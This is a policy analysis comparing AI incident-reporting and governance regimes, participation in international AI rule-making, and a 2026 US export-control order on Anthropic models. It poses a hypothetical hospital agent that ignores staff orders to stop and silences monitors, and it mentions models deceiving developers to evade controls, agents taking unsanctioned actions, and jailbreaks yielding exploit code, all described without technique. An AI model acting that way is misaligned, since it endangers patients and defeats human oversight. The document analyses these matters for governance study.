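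SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" also covers threats to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. An evaluation of whether Model B helps a novice make a pathogen would be relevant to both laws, but one of whether it can manipulate voters would matter mainly in the EU.

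### One incident under three regimes

Suppose a software firm uses Model B to build an agent that manages equipment on hospital wards. After a faulty update, the agent ignores staff who tell it to stop and silences patient monitors in Rotterdam, Busan and Sacramento. One patient dies in each city.

In the EU, the company that developed Model B has to report a "serious incident" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. According to the law firm Freshfields, qualifying outcomes include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringement of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Serious harm to property or the environment also qualifies. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these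 reports, and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Article 55 requires the report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The company would therefore have ten days from learning that Model B was involved. If it had not signed, the Commission would have to judge whether it had reported quickly enough.

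The firm that built the hospital agent faces a separate set of rules. Article 73 of the AI Act covers incidents involving high-risk systems, and the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the reporting deadlines as fifteen days in general, ten for a death and two for the most serious disruptions of infrastructure. But the 2026 amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems, so the agent's builder probably has no duty to report under the AI Act yet, although medical-device law may impose one. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendments also give the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider developed the underlying model, so it would oversee both the model and the agent if the same company had built them.

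California also places the duty on the model's developer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury. An agent that ignores commands to stop arguably fits this definition. The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for instance because other hospitals still run the faulty update, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

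If Model B meets all three conditions, South Korea's Framework Act requires the company to have arrangements for responding to incidents, but not to report each incident to the government. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found in May 2026 that no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York had enacted a reporting duty specific to AI. Authorities in Busan would have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical devices, or on the company's goodwill.

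| | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developer of a model with systemic risk | No duty to report each incident | Frontier developer |
| To whom | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The ministry receives results of risk management | Office of Emergency Services |
| Trigger in this case | A death | None | Loss of control causing death |
| Deadline | Without undue delay (ten days for signatories to the Code) | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
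| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won for defying a corrective order | $1 million per violation |

The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine for a company with $2 billion in turnover is $60 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to impose such fines since 2 August 2026. California's maximum is $1 million for a single violation. South Korea's is roughly $20,000 and applies only if the company defies an order to correct a breach, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Only the EU's maximum is large enough to matter financially to this company, though an official finding against it in any jurisdiction could still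 deter customers.

### Conflict, duplication and gaps

Two regimes conflict when one forbids what the other requires. They duplicate each other when both require similar work, and leave a gap when neither covers an event that plausibly needs attention. The hospital incident shows duplication and gaps but no conflict. The company can satisfy the EU and California by preparing two reports on the same facts and meeting the earlier deadline for each recipient. New York's RAISE Act adds another report from 2027. The Act borrows California's definition of an incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* gives the Act's deadline as 72 hours. California can accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*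 explains, but that provision does not extend to EU rules.

A company can comply with two regimes when one permits what the other forbids. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, suggest that a healthcare algorithm built to the EU's strict data rules could violate American state laws that permit broader collection of biometric data. But those state laws do not require the broader collection, so a company that follows the EU rules breaks neither law, though it may lose useful data.

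Regimes could still impose conflicting requirements. The AI Act gives the Commission power to demand access to a model for evaluation, and the US government can use export controls to restrict foreign access to advanced models. If the Commission ordered access to Model B while the Commerce Department forbade it, the company could not obey both. The three statutes compared here do not create that conflict by themselves.

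The gaps are easier to document. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting triggers in the AI Act and SB 53. It also develops its own eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented cases. Under these criteria, five cases called for escalation, two called for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The exercise also showed which features of the criteria determined these results.

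One such feature is whether harm must already have occurred. Suppose the staff in Rotterdam noticed the silent monitors in time and nobody was hurt. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would require a report, although the same fault might kill someone elsewhere the next day. Aviation regulators, by contrast, investigate near misses. The same problem arises if a thief copies Model B's parameters but no one has yet used them to cause harm. Gomez and colleagues propose automatic reporting for a short list of such events, modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that a state must report even a single case of smallpox immediately. The EU's Code partly fills the gap by asking signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters, within five days.

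California requires a kind of early warning that has no direct equivalent in the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a developer must report when a frontier model deceives it to evade the developer's controls, even if no one is injured, provided that the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues found that this was the only reporting trigger in SB 53 that did not depend on confirmed harm.

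The EU's trigger is wider for less dramatic failures. Suppose the hospital agent obeyed its users but recommended a dose that killed one patient. The death would count as a serious incident in the EU. In California it would probably not count, because no one had lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. But some of the EU's terms are hard to apply. A developer has no obvious way to tell from its usage data when an output has infringed a law protecting fundamental rights.

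Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues cite the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. They judged that a single image might rate as moderate harm, but that the whole episode was severe. EU rules for the financial sector already require firms to add together related computer failures with the same cause, which offers a precedent for AI. Slow harms are even harder to assess because no single event marks their start. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers should monitor this rate and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses.

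These findings deserve some caution because Gomez and colleagues assessed their ten cases against their own criteria rather than the two laws, and their conclusions about the laws rest on reading the texts. The sample is also small, and they acknowledge that other assessors might classify some cases differently. Still, the gaps are visible in the wording of the statutes, and they limit what interoperability can achieve. Even if a regulator in Seoul accepted European or Californian reports as evidence, it would not learn of near misses that neither law requires anyone to report.

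### Do small firms bear most of the cost?

A common argument for aligning AI rules is that divergence hurts small firms most. In *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, an opinion article from April 2025, Faveri and colleagues contend that incoherent rules give large enterprises an unfair advantage. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an essay from March 2026, argues that multinationals can afford teams of lawyers and compliance specialists while start-ups often cannot. This is plausible because many compliance costs are fixed. If legal advice on three regimes cost $300,000, it would take 0.015% of the example company's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a firm that earned $3 million. But neither piece offers data on what firms spend.

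The longer report that Faveri and colleagues published in November 2025, with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, compares differing AI regulations to the two incompatible mobile network standards of the 1990s and early 2000s. Companies such as Nokia and Qualcomm could support both standards, but smaller handset makers could not. The comparison fits AI regulation only loosely, because a handset maker needed different radio hardware for each standard, whereas a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change the accompanying documents. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that maintaining different levels of documentation is therefore cheap compared with building the model. The argument weakens if a regulator requires changes to the model itself.

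The thresholds also exempt most small firms from the duties compared here. Training a model above 10^23 operations once cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Model A took 360 times as much compute and Model B 1,800 times as much, so even after large falls in the price of computing, few small firms could have trained either. California's revenue test narrows the group further. A start-up that builds a product on Model B does not take on the developer's duties, and it benefits from some of them, since the EU requires the developer to tell it how the model works. Differences between regimes burden such a firm mainly through rules about systems and their uses, and through older laws on privacy and consumer protection.

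The EU's rules could nevertheless heavily burden a medium-sized developer. Article 51 has no revenue test, so a company that earned €50 million and trained a model like A would have the same Article 55 duties as Google. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, because the limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a small company for a minor breach. But if dozens of models pass 10^25 FLOP, as Bertuzzi reported, more of their developers will probably be companies of this size.

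Supporters of interoperability also often cite a trade figure. In an opinion article, Faveri and colleagues wrote that, according to APEC, interoperable frameworks could boost cross-border AI services by 11 to 44% a year. The figure comes from *Economic Impact of Adopting Digital Trade Rules* (2023), which the consultancy Access Partnership produced for the Asia-Pacific group, but the study did not measure that effect.

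The APEC study examined thirteen kinds of provision in trade agreements, such as those on electronic invoicing, electronic signatures, spam, cybersecurity and the free movement of data. None concerned AI. Using trade data up to 2018, the study estimated how much trade rose after each provision took effect. It did this with a gravity model, a standard statistical method that predicts trade between two economies from characteristics such as their size and the barriers between them.

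The range of 11 to 44% covers only the individual provisions that had a statistically significant positive effect, so it tends to overstate the typical effect. Each figure is a total over two or three years, not an annual rate. In the study's example, an electronic invoicing provision adds $40 million over three years to trade that began at $100 million, whereas growth of 44% a year would nearly triple trade in that time. The effects cannot be added together because the study did not account for interactions between provisions.

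APEC's combined estimate is much smaller. Each additional provision was associated with a 2.3% rise in trade in services that suppliers can deliver digitally, such as finance or consulting. Together, the provisions that took effect between 2000 and 2018 added about $40 billion, or 2.9%, to this trade in 2018. The study found no significant overall effect on goods and services that customers order online. It also found no evidence that growth in digitally deliverable services trade had led governments to adopt the provisions. Legally binding provisions had no more observable effect than non-binding ones. APEC suggests this may be because governments bind themselves only to what they can already do.

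Faveri and colleagues' November 2025 report correctly describes the range as an effect of digital trade rules, but the range is weak evidence about AI regulation. Agreeing to accept electronic invoices removes a specific obstacle to a sale, while aligning the EU's and California's incident reports would save a few very large developers some duplicated paperwork. The APEC study also did not compare gains for small and large firms, so it cannot show which of them divergence hurts more. Testing that claim would require figures on how much firms of different sizes spend to comply with each additional regime, and how many stay out of a market because of the cost.

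## Who takes part in writing the rules?

In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body counted how many states took part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count, although several of the bodies have since grown. The total also depends on which initiatives one includes. For example, the advisory body left out the Friends Group of the Hiroshima Process, whose members include Cambodia and Laos. A count of this kind also treats signing a finished declaration as equal to taking part in treaty negotiations, although a government can change the text only by negotiating.

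### Who belongs to each body

| Body | Members | From Africa | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries, with the EU taking part | None | No |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | 66 countries and regions (March 2026) | Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria (October 2025) | No (October 2025) |
| Global Partnership on AI | 46 countries and the EU | Senegal | No |
| Council of Europe treaty negotiations | 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states | None | No |
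| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 9 countries and the EU at its founding | Kenya | No |
| ISO and IEC committee on AI standards | National delegations with equal votes | Includes Egypt | Yes |

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other governments can support its Hiroshima code of conduct by joining the Friends Group. Newsday reported that the group had some 49 members when Japan launched it in May 2024. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, listed 57 countries and the EU. The group had 66 members by March 2026, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), but only 34 attended that meeting. Brazil attended as an observer.

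The OECD is harder to join, but states can adhere to its AI principles without becoming members. Okolo and Raji list Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay among those that have done so. The OECD also runs the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began separately in 2020 with fifteen founding members and merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. By the OECD's count, GPAI had 44 member countries, including Brazil, India, Senegal and Singapore, before Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Members take part "on equal footing", according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, but a new country must first meet conditions for entry. GPAI (2026) says it aims to expand "on the basis of shared values", and Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that members interpret that phrase broadly.

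Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty. Schwab and colleagues point out that five of them were Latin American and none was African. No state from South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia took part either. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council's AI committee as observers only in 2025, after ministers had adopted the text. Of the Latin American negotiators, Uruguay had signed the treaty by October 2026, but Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru had not.

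The International Network, which links the state-backed institutes that test advanced models, is much smaller. Its founding members in November 2024 were the EU and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only founding country that was not high-income. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the network less exactly, as bringing together organisations from ten countries.

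Technical standards come from private bodies made up of national delegations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standards from their joint AI committee are voluntary, but a legislature can make one binding by referring to it in a law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that each delegation has an equal vote and that the members include Brazil, Egypt and India. Formally, the committee is therefore the most equal of the bodies in the table.

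Thirteen independent experts chosen by the European Commission drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Around a thousand participants commented on the drafts, including American developers, academics and civil society groups. The Commission and the EU's member states then judged whether the Code was adequate, and governments outside the EU had no part in that decision. The EU thus kept control of the most detailed rules for frontier models, although it hosts no frontier developer.

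### Four ways of being left out

A government can be absent from negotiations altogether, as African states were from the Council of Europe's. It can have a seat but no influence on the agenda, or too few staff and too little expertise to participate effectively. It can also take part fully and still lack information that only the companies hold.

A country can belong to the Friends Group without influencing its agenda. The G7 had finished the code six months before the group existed, so the group's members joined in support of a text they had not written. They can now propose projects under an action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced in March. An annex sets out the plans of twenty organisations and lists nine as American, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, four as Japanese and none as African. Egypt's communications ministry helps lead seminars on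 governance, but Kenya and Nigeria do not lead any activities. Singapore does much more. It will help compare the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's guide on AI, hold a workshop on the safety of chatbots and lead a session on the risks of AI agents.

A shortage of staff and expertise is harder to document, because governments rarely disclose it, but Laos offers indirect evidence. It belongs to the Friends Group and took part in the March 2026 meeting at ministerial level, yet the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) gave it 0.6 out of 100 for AI policy, which suggests that few of its officials work on the subject. Others evidently see a need for training. In the same week as the meeting, Japan hosted AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries (Japan's Foreign Ministry, *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South*, 2026),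 and the World Bank announced an academy to build skills in poorer countries.

Countries with little technical expertise also get less influence from their equal vote on the ISO and IEC committee. The committee works on proposals from its members, so a delegation that cannot draft one can only react to others' drafts. China, by contrast, aimed to help write more than twenty international AI standards by 2026, according to the Policy Network on AI's *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft paper for the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a globally inclusive committee high on legitimacy but low on expertise and speed. The paper favors leaving safety thresholds for frontier models to a smaller group of like-minded countries. That might produce better thresholds sooner, but it would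 exclude most governments from the standards that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

Membership does not guarantee access to company information either. Developers report on their practices voluntarily under the Hiroshima Process, and 25 organisations had published reports by May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the American policy group CAIDP. Members of the Friends Group see what those organisations choose to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute can observe models directly. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 it disclosed nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Governments without such access had to wait for the institute or the developers to publish their accounts.

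### Are Global Majority priorities sidelined?

Okolo and Raji argue that exclusion from rule-making results from a wider inequality. Building advanced AI takes computing power, data and specialists, which a few countries have in abundance. The rest adopt systems designed for other conditions, and the design choices of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Baidu become standards in practice. Western governments then lead in writing the formal rules, and other countries copy these rules, particularly the EU's, even where their economies and capacity for enforcement are very different. In Okolo and Raji's account, economic and regulatory power reinforce each other, and joining a rule-making body late does little to change this.

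The African Union's continental AI strategy of July 2024 illustrates the priorities at stake. Okolo and Raji divide the risks it identifies into several groups. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres' threat to water supplies. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. Another group, concerning African values, includes the loss of indigenous knowledge. In CAIDP's summary of the Hiroshima code's eleven actions, the closest match to these risks is an action on using AI to address global challenges.

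This comparison supports Okolo and Raji, but not conclusively. The G7 wrote its code for companies that develop the most advanced systems, and such a code would probably include little about unemployment whoever drafted it. Okolo and Raji also give better evidence that African governments were absent than that negotiators set their priorities aside. Showing the latter would require proposals that African governments made and others rejected, and no African government took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations to make any. Similar wording is ambiguous too. The seven principles in ASEAN's guide resemble the OECD's, which could mean that Southeast Asian governments deferred to the OECD or that they agreed with it.

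Some of the evidence is also out of date. Okolo and Raji describe a "glaring absence" of Global Majority leadership at the AI summits, but India hosted the February 2026 summit. They reported no Global Majority signatories to the Council of Europe treaty as of July 2025, but Uruguay has since signed it.

Okolo and Raji do acknowledge countertrends, most of them regional. Chile hosted a summit in October 2023 that produced the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics. Rwanda hosted one in April 2025 with more than 2,000 delegates, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the resulting declaration. To turn such meetings into influence elsewhere, they recommend money for travel and research, training for officials, rotating leadership of international forums, and working groups on standards that suit places with poor internet connections. These proposals deal with agendas, staff and expertise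 as well as membership, but none would require developers to disclose anything.

Adams and colleagues raise a related concern that, if rich countries and large companies set the terms of interoperability, models and services will cross borders more easily than rights and remedies. They therefore argue that countries in the Global South should treat interoperability as "something to negotiate, not import", preferably with positions agreed among themselves. Their work is not fully independent of Okolo's, since Okolo was one of the experts who advised them on their method.

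### What the Global Index on Responsible AI measures

The Global Index compares how 135 countries and territories govern AI at home. Researchers in each one answered questionnaires of up to 382 questions about the period from November 2023 to September 2025, and a central team reviewed the evidence. The Index groups its indicators into five equally weighted dimensions, such as labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. The score for each dimension combines three components:

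Dimension score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society engagement + 0.3 × enabling conditions

AI policy covers laws, strategies and government programmes. Enabling conditions are broader features of a country, such as the rule of law or the affordability of devices, and the data on them come from existing datasets. Adams and colleagues average the scores for the five dimensions, then reduce the result by up to 10% if they find credible evidence that the government uses AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance.

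The average score was 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. Where a country had a policy on one of the Index's topics, researchers found evidence of implementation in 66% of cases in the North and 45% in the South. In the North, 42% of the policies were non-binding, compared with 78% in the South.

Several features of the method widen or blur these gaps. Kosovo scored zero for AI policy but 18.6 overall, ahead of 32 other countries, almost entirely because of its enabling conditions. These tend to be better in richer countries, so part of the gap between North and South has little to do with AI. The Index also credits the AI Act separately to each of the 21 EU members it assesses, and the Act accounts for 51 of the 76 cases worldwide in which protections became enforceable between the first and second editions. The Index defines "implementation" broadly enough that a training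 course can count. Researchers found courses or workshops in 70 countries but independent oversight bodies in fewer than 30.

The penalty for government misuse is small. China's dimension scores average 48.4, and the maximum reduction lowered its score only to 43.6. Adams and colleagues concede that a country engaged in serious violations can still score relatively well. Researchers relied on public evidence, so a government that publishes little may look less active than it is and score too low.

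The Index does not measure international participation or assess companies, so a government's score does not show whether it had a say in the Hiroshima code. The Index also cannot explain why binding rules are scarcer in the South. Two forewords to the report emphasise different causes. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme stresses finance, infrastructure and technical capacity, as well as bargaining power. Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, plays down capacity and argues that these governments mainly lack bargaining power over technologies they depend on and cannot replace. Training and money would help a good deal if Opp is right, but much less if Dhar is.

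### Is the lack of a frontier developer the cause?

South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and Brazil all regulate models that companies elsewhere have built, but they differ in income, alliances and administrative capacity.

| | South Korea | Singapore | Kenya | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a frontier developer | No | No | No | No |
| Income group | High | High | Lower middle | Upper middle |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | Member | Member | Member | Observer |
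| Global Partnership on AI | Founding member | Founding member | Not a member | Member |
| Council of Europe negotiations | No | No | No | No |
| International Network | Founding member | Founding member | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| Global Index score, 2026 | 47.7 | 45.2 | 39.5 | 63.3 |

None of these four countries has a frontier developer, so the lack of one cannot explain the differences between them. Hosting a developer also does not guarantee a country a place in the bodies that write the rules. China hosts frontier developers but does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, and it was not a founding member of the International Network. South Korea belongs to all of these except the G7.

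Income is a better guide to who takes part, since the two high-income countries have the most seats. But Kenya, the poorest of the four, helped to found the International Network, unlike Brazil. It was also on the Friends Group's list in October 2025, unlike Switzerland.

Alliances explain why South Korea is in so many of these bodies and China in so few. The G7 and the OECD grew out of ties between the United States and other market democracies, and later bodies drew on the same group of countries. Formal alliance status is still a poor guide to membership. The United States has designated South Korea, Brazil and, since June 2024, Kenya as major non-NATO allies, but not Singapore. Brazil's membership of BRICS alongside China and Russia does not explain its absence from the Friends Group either, because India and Egypt belong to both. Brazil may have preferred to stay outside, since it was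 able to attend the Tokyo meeting as an observer. Membership lists do not show whether an absent country declined to join or was never invited.

State capacity predicts membership poorly if the Global Index is a fair measure of it. Brazil has by far the highest score of the four but not the most seats. Capacity does seem to affect what a government achieves once it has joined. The Policy Network on AI describes how Singapore's regulator worked with the US standards agency to map Singapore's AI testing framework, AI Verify, onto the American risk management framework. Such practical work on interoperability requires specialists. South Korea hosted the second AI summit. Kenya belongs to the Friends Group but leads none of its projects.

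Four countries are too few to separate these causes, especially since South Korea and Singapore are both rich, friendly with Washington and administratively strong. But the comparison suggests that lacking a frontier developer does not by itself explain why states are excluded. Membership seems to depend more on alliances and income, and influence on the agenda more on administrative capacity.

Hosting a developer probably matters most for access to information. The US government can press companies on its own territory to show it a model before release, and it has other powers over those that refuse. South Korea and Singapore take part in writing the rules, but they depend on what foreign companies agree to share or on the conditions they can set for selling in their markets. The EU has gone furthest in requiring disclosure as a condition of sale, because few developers are willing to give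 up its customers. Kenya could adopt the same requirement, but a developer would lose far less by leaving its market.

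## How are countries without a frontier developer affected?

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the American developer Anthropic. The ban lasted 18 days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the ban the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The episode also illustrates several less sudden effects of lacking a frontier developer.

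### The June 2026 access order

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its models to find and fix flaws in software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

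Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that the finding reached US officials through Amazon's chief executive. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company received the order to suspend access on 12 June, without details of the government's security concern. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it withdrew both models from everyone.

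The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The department can also issue such letters quickly because they do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to the undersecretary responsible for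 export controls, quoted by S&P Global.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when foreign members of Glasswing could use Mythos 5.

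### What foreign users lost

Some governments lost access they had only just obtained. Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) notes that the Canadian government had gained access to Mythos earlier in June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days.

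The order also affected companies with staff in several countries. Legion, a start-up that makes legal software, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Media UK. The company argues that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers.

Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports on an open letter in which security chiefs and researchers, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Their argument depends on attackers having other models that are nearly as good. The argument applied to American defenders too until 26 June, when the effects began to differ by country. An approved American power company could then let its foreign employees use Mythos 5, while a power company in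 Canada or Germany could not use it at all.

The immediate losses were probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models remained available. The order had a larger effect on what foreign governments expected. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making it normal to cut off foreign services.

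European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and operate its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Mythos and would rather secure access through contracts and trade policy. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen points out that Europe lacks the large data centres and power supply that its own models would need.

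### Testing a model without the power to stop it

The UK's AI Security Institute tested both Anthropic models before release. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed the testing but did not promise to introduce the power.

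Anthropic's decision to go ahead was not necessarily reckless. The company had said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that perfect resistance is probably impossible. But the British government could only advise the company. The US government, which had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, was able to force the model off the market three days after launch.

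Early access was still useful to Britain. The minister said the government had used what it learned to advise companies and regulators on their defences. A country without such an institute would have had to prepare from published information.

The EU has more legal power than the UK, but the Commission could not use it against model developers until 2 August, a month after Fable 5 returned. That power would not have solved the June problem in any case, because the power to keep a dangerous model out of a market does not let a government obtain a model that another government is withholding.

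### What governments learn before a release

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, explains that under the June executive order the US government gets its preview, of up to 30 days, before any other partner, and that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. A foreign government therefore cannot tell from published rules whether Washington has already examined a given model. The EU's compute threshold, by contrast, is public.

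After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government more than access to the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company committed to giving officials early access to its safeguards, assigning technical staff to work with government testers, and providing computing power for their research. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share its reports on attackers with them before publishing. Anthropic made no equivalent promise to other governments in that post.

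| Government | What it can receive before release | Basis | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The model and its safeguards, with help from the developer's staff | Voluntary framework and company promises | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before release |
| United Kingdom | Models that companies choose to share | Voluntary cooperation | Tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra early, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1 |
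| EU | The developer's own safety report, if it has signed the Code of Practice | AI Act and Code of Practice | Its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 three months after release |
| Most others | Whatever companies or other governments publish | None | Relied on public accounts and the press |

British access became less certain in September. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations received it. According to the Financial Times, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release. Anthropic has not explained the decision, and the UK had no legal power to require access. The decision may have been an exception, since OpenAI had shared GPT-6 Astra with the institute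 only days earlier, but ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

The EU was further behind. When its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not access. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. If so, the EU's stronger legal powers may make developers less willing to cooperate voluntarily.

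News of the jailbreak spread just as unevenly. Amazon's finding went to US officials, who acted on it before the public knew about it. Four days after the order, a peer asked whether Anthropic was fixing the problem, and the British minister replied only that the government was in touch with Washington. Anthropic published its detailed account on 30 June, after settling the matter with the US government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that in late June foreign governments still did not know when they would regain access.

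### Safeguards and compliance rules designed elsewhere

A country that uses a foreign model is also subject to the developer's judgement about which requests are too dangerous to answer. For Fable 5, Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests and answers. The company deliberately sets them to block some harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them is still unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

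To resolve the June dispute, Anthropic worked with the US government on a stricter classifier. In more than 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon reported, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. A programmer in Jakarta received the same filter as one in Chicago, although only the US government had taken part in the negotiations. No one was required to consult Indonesia, though it might have chosen the same balance between safety and convenience.

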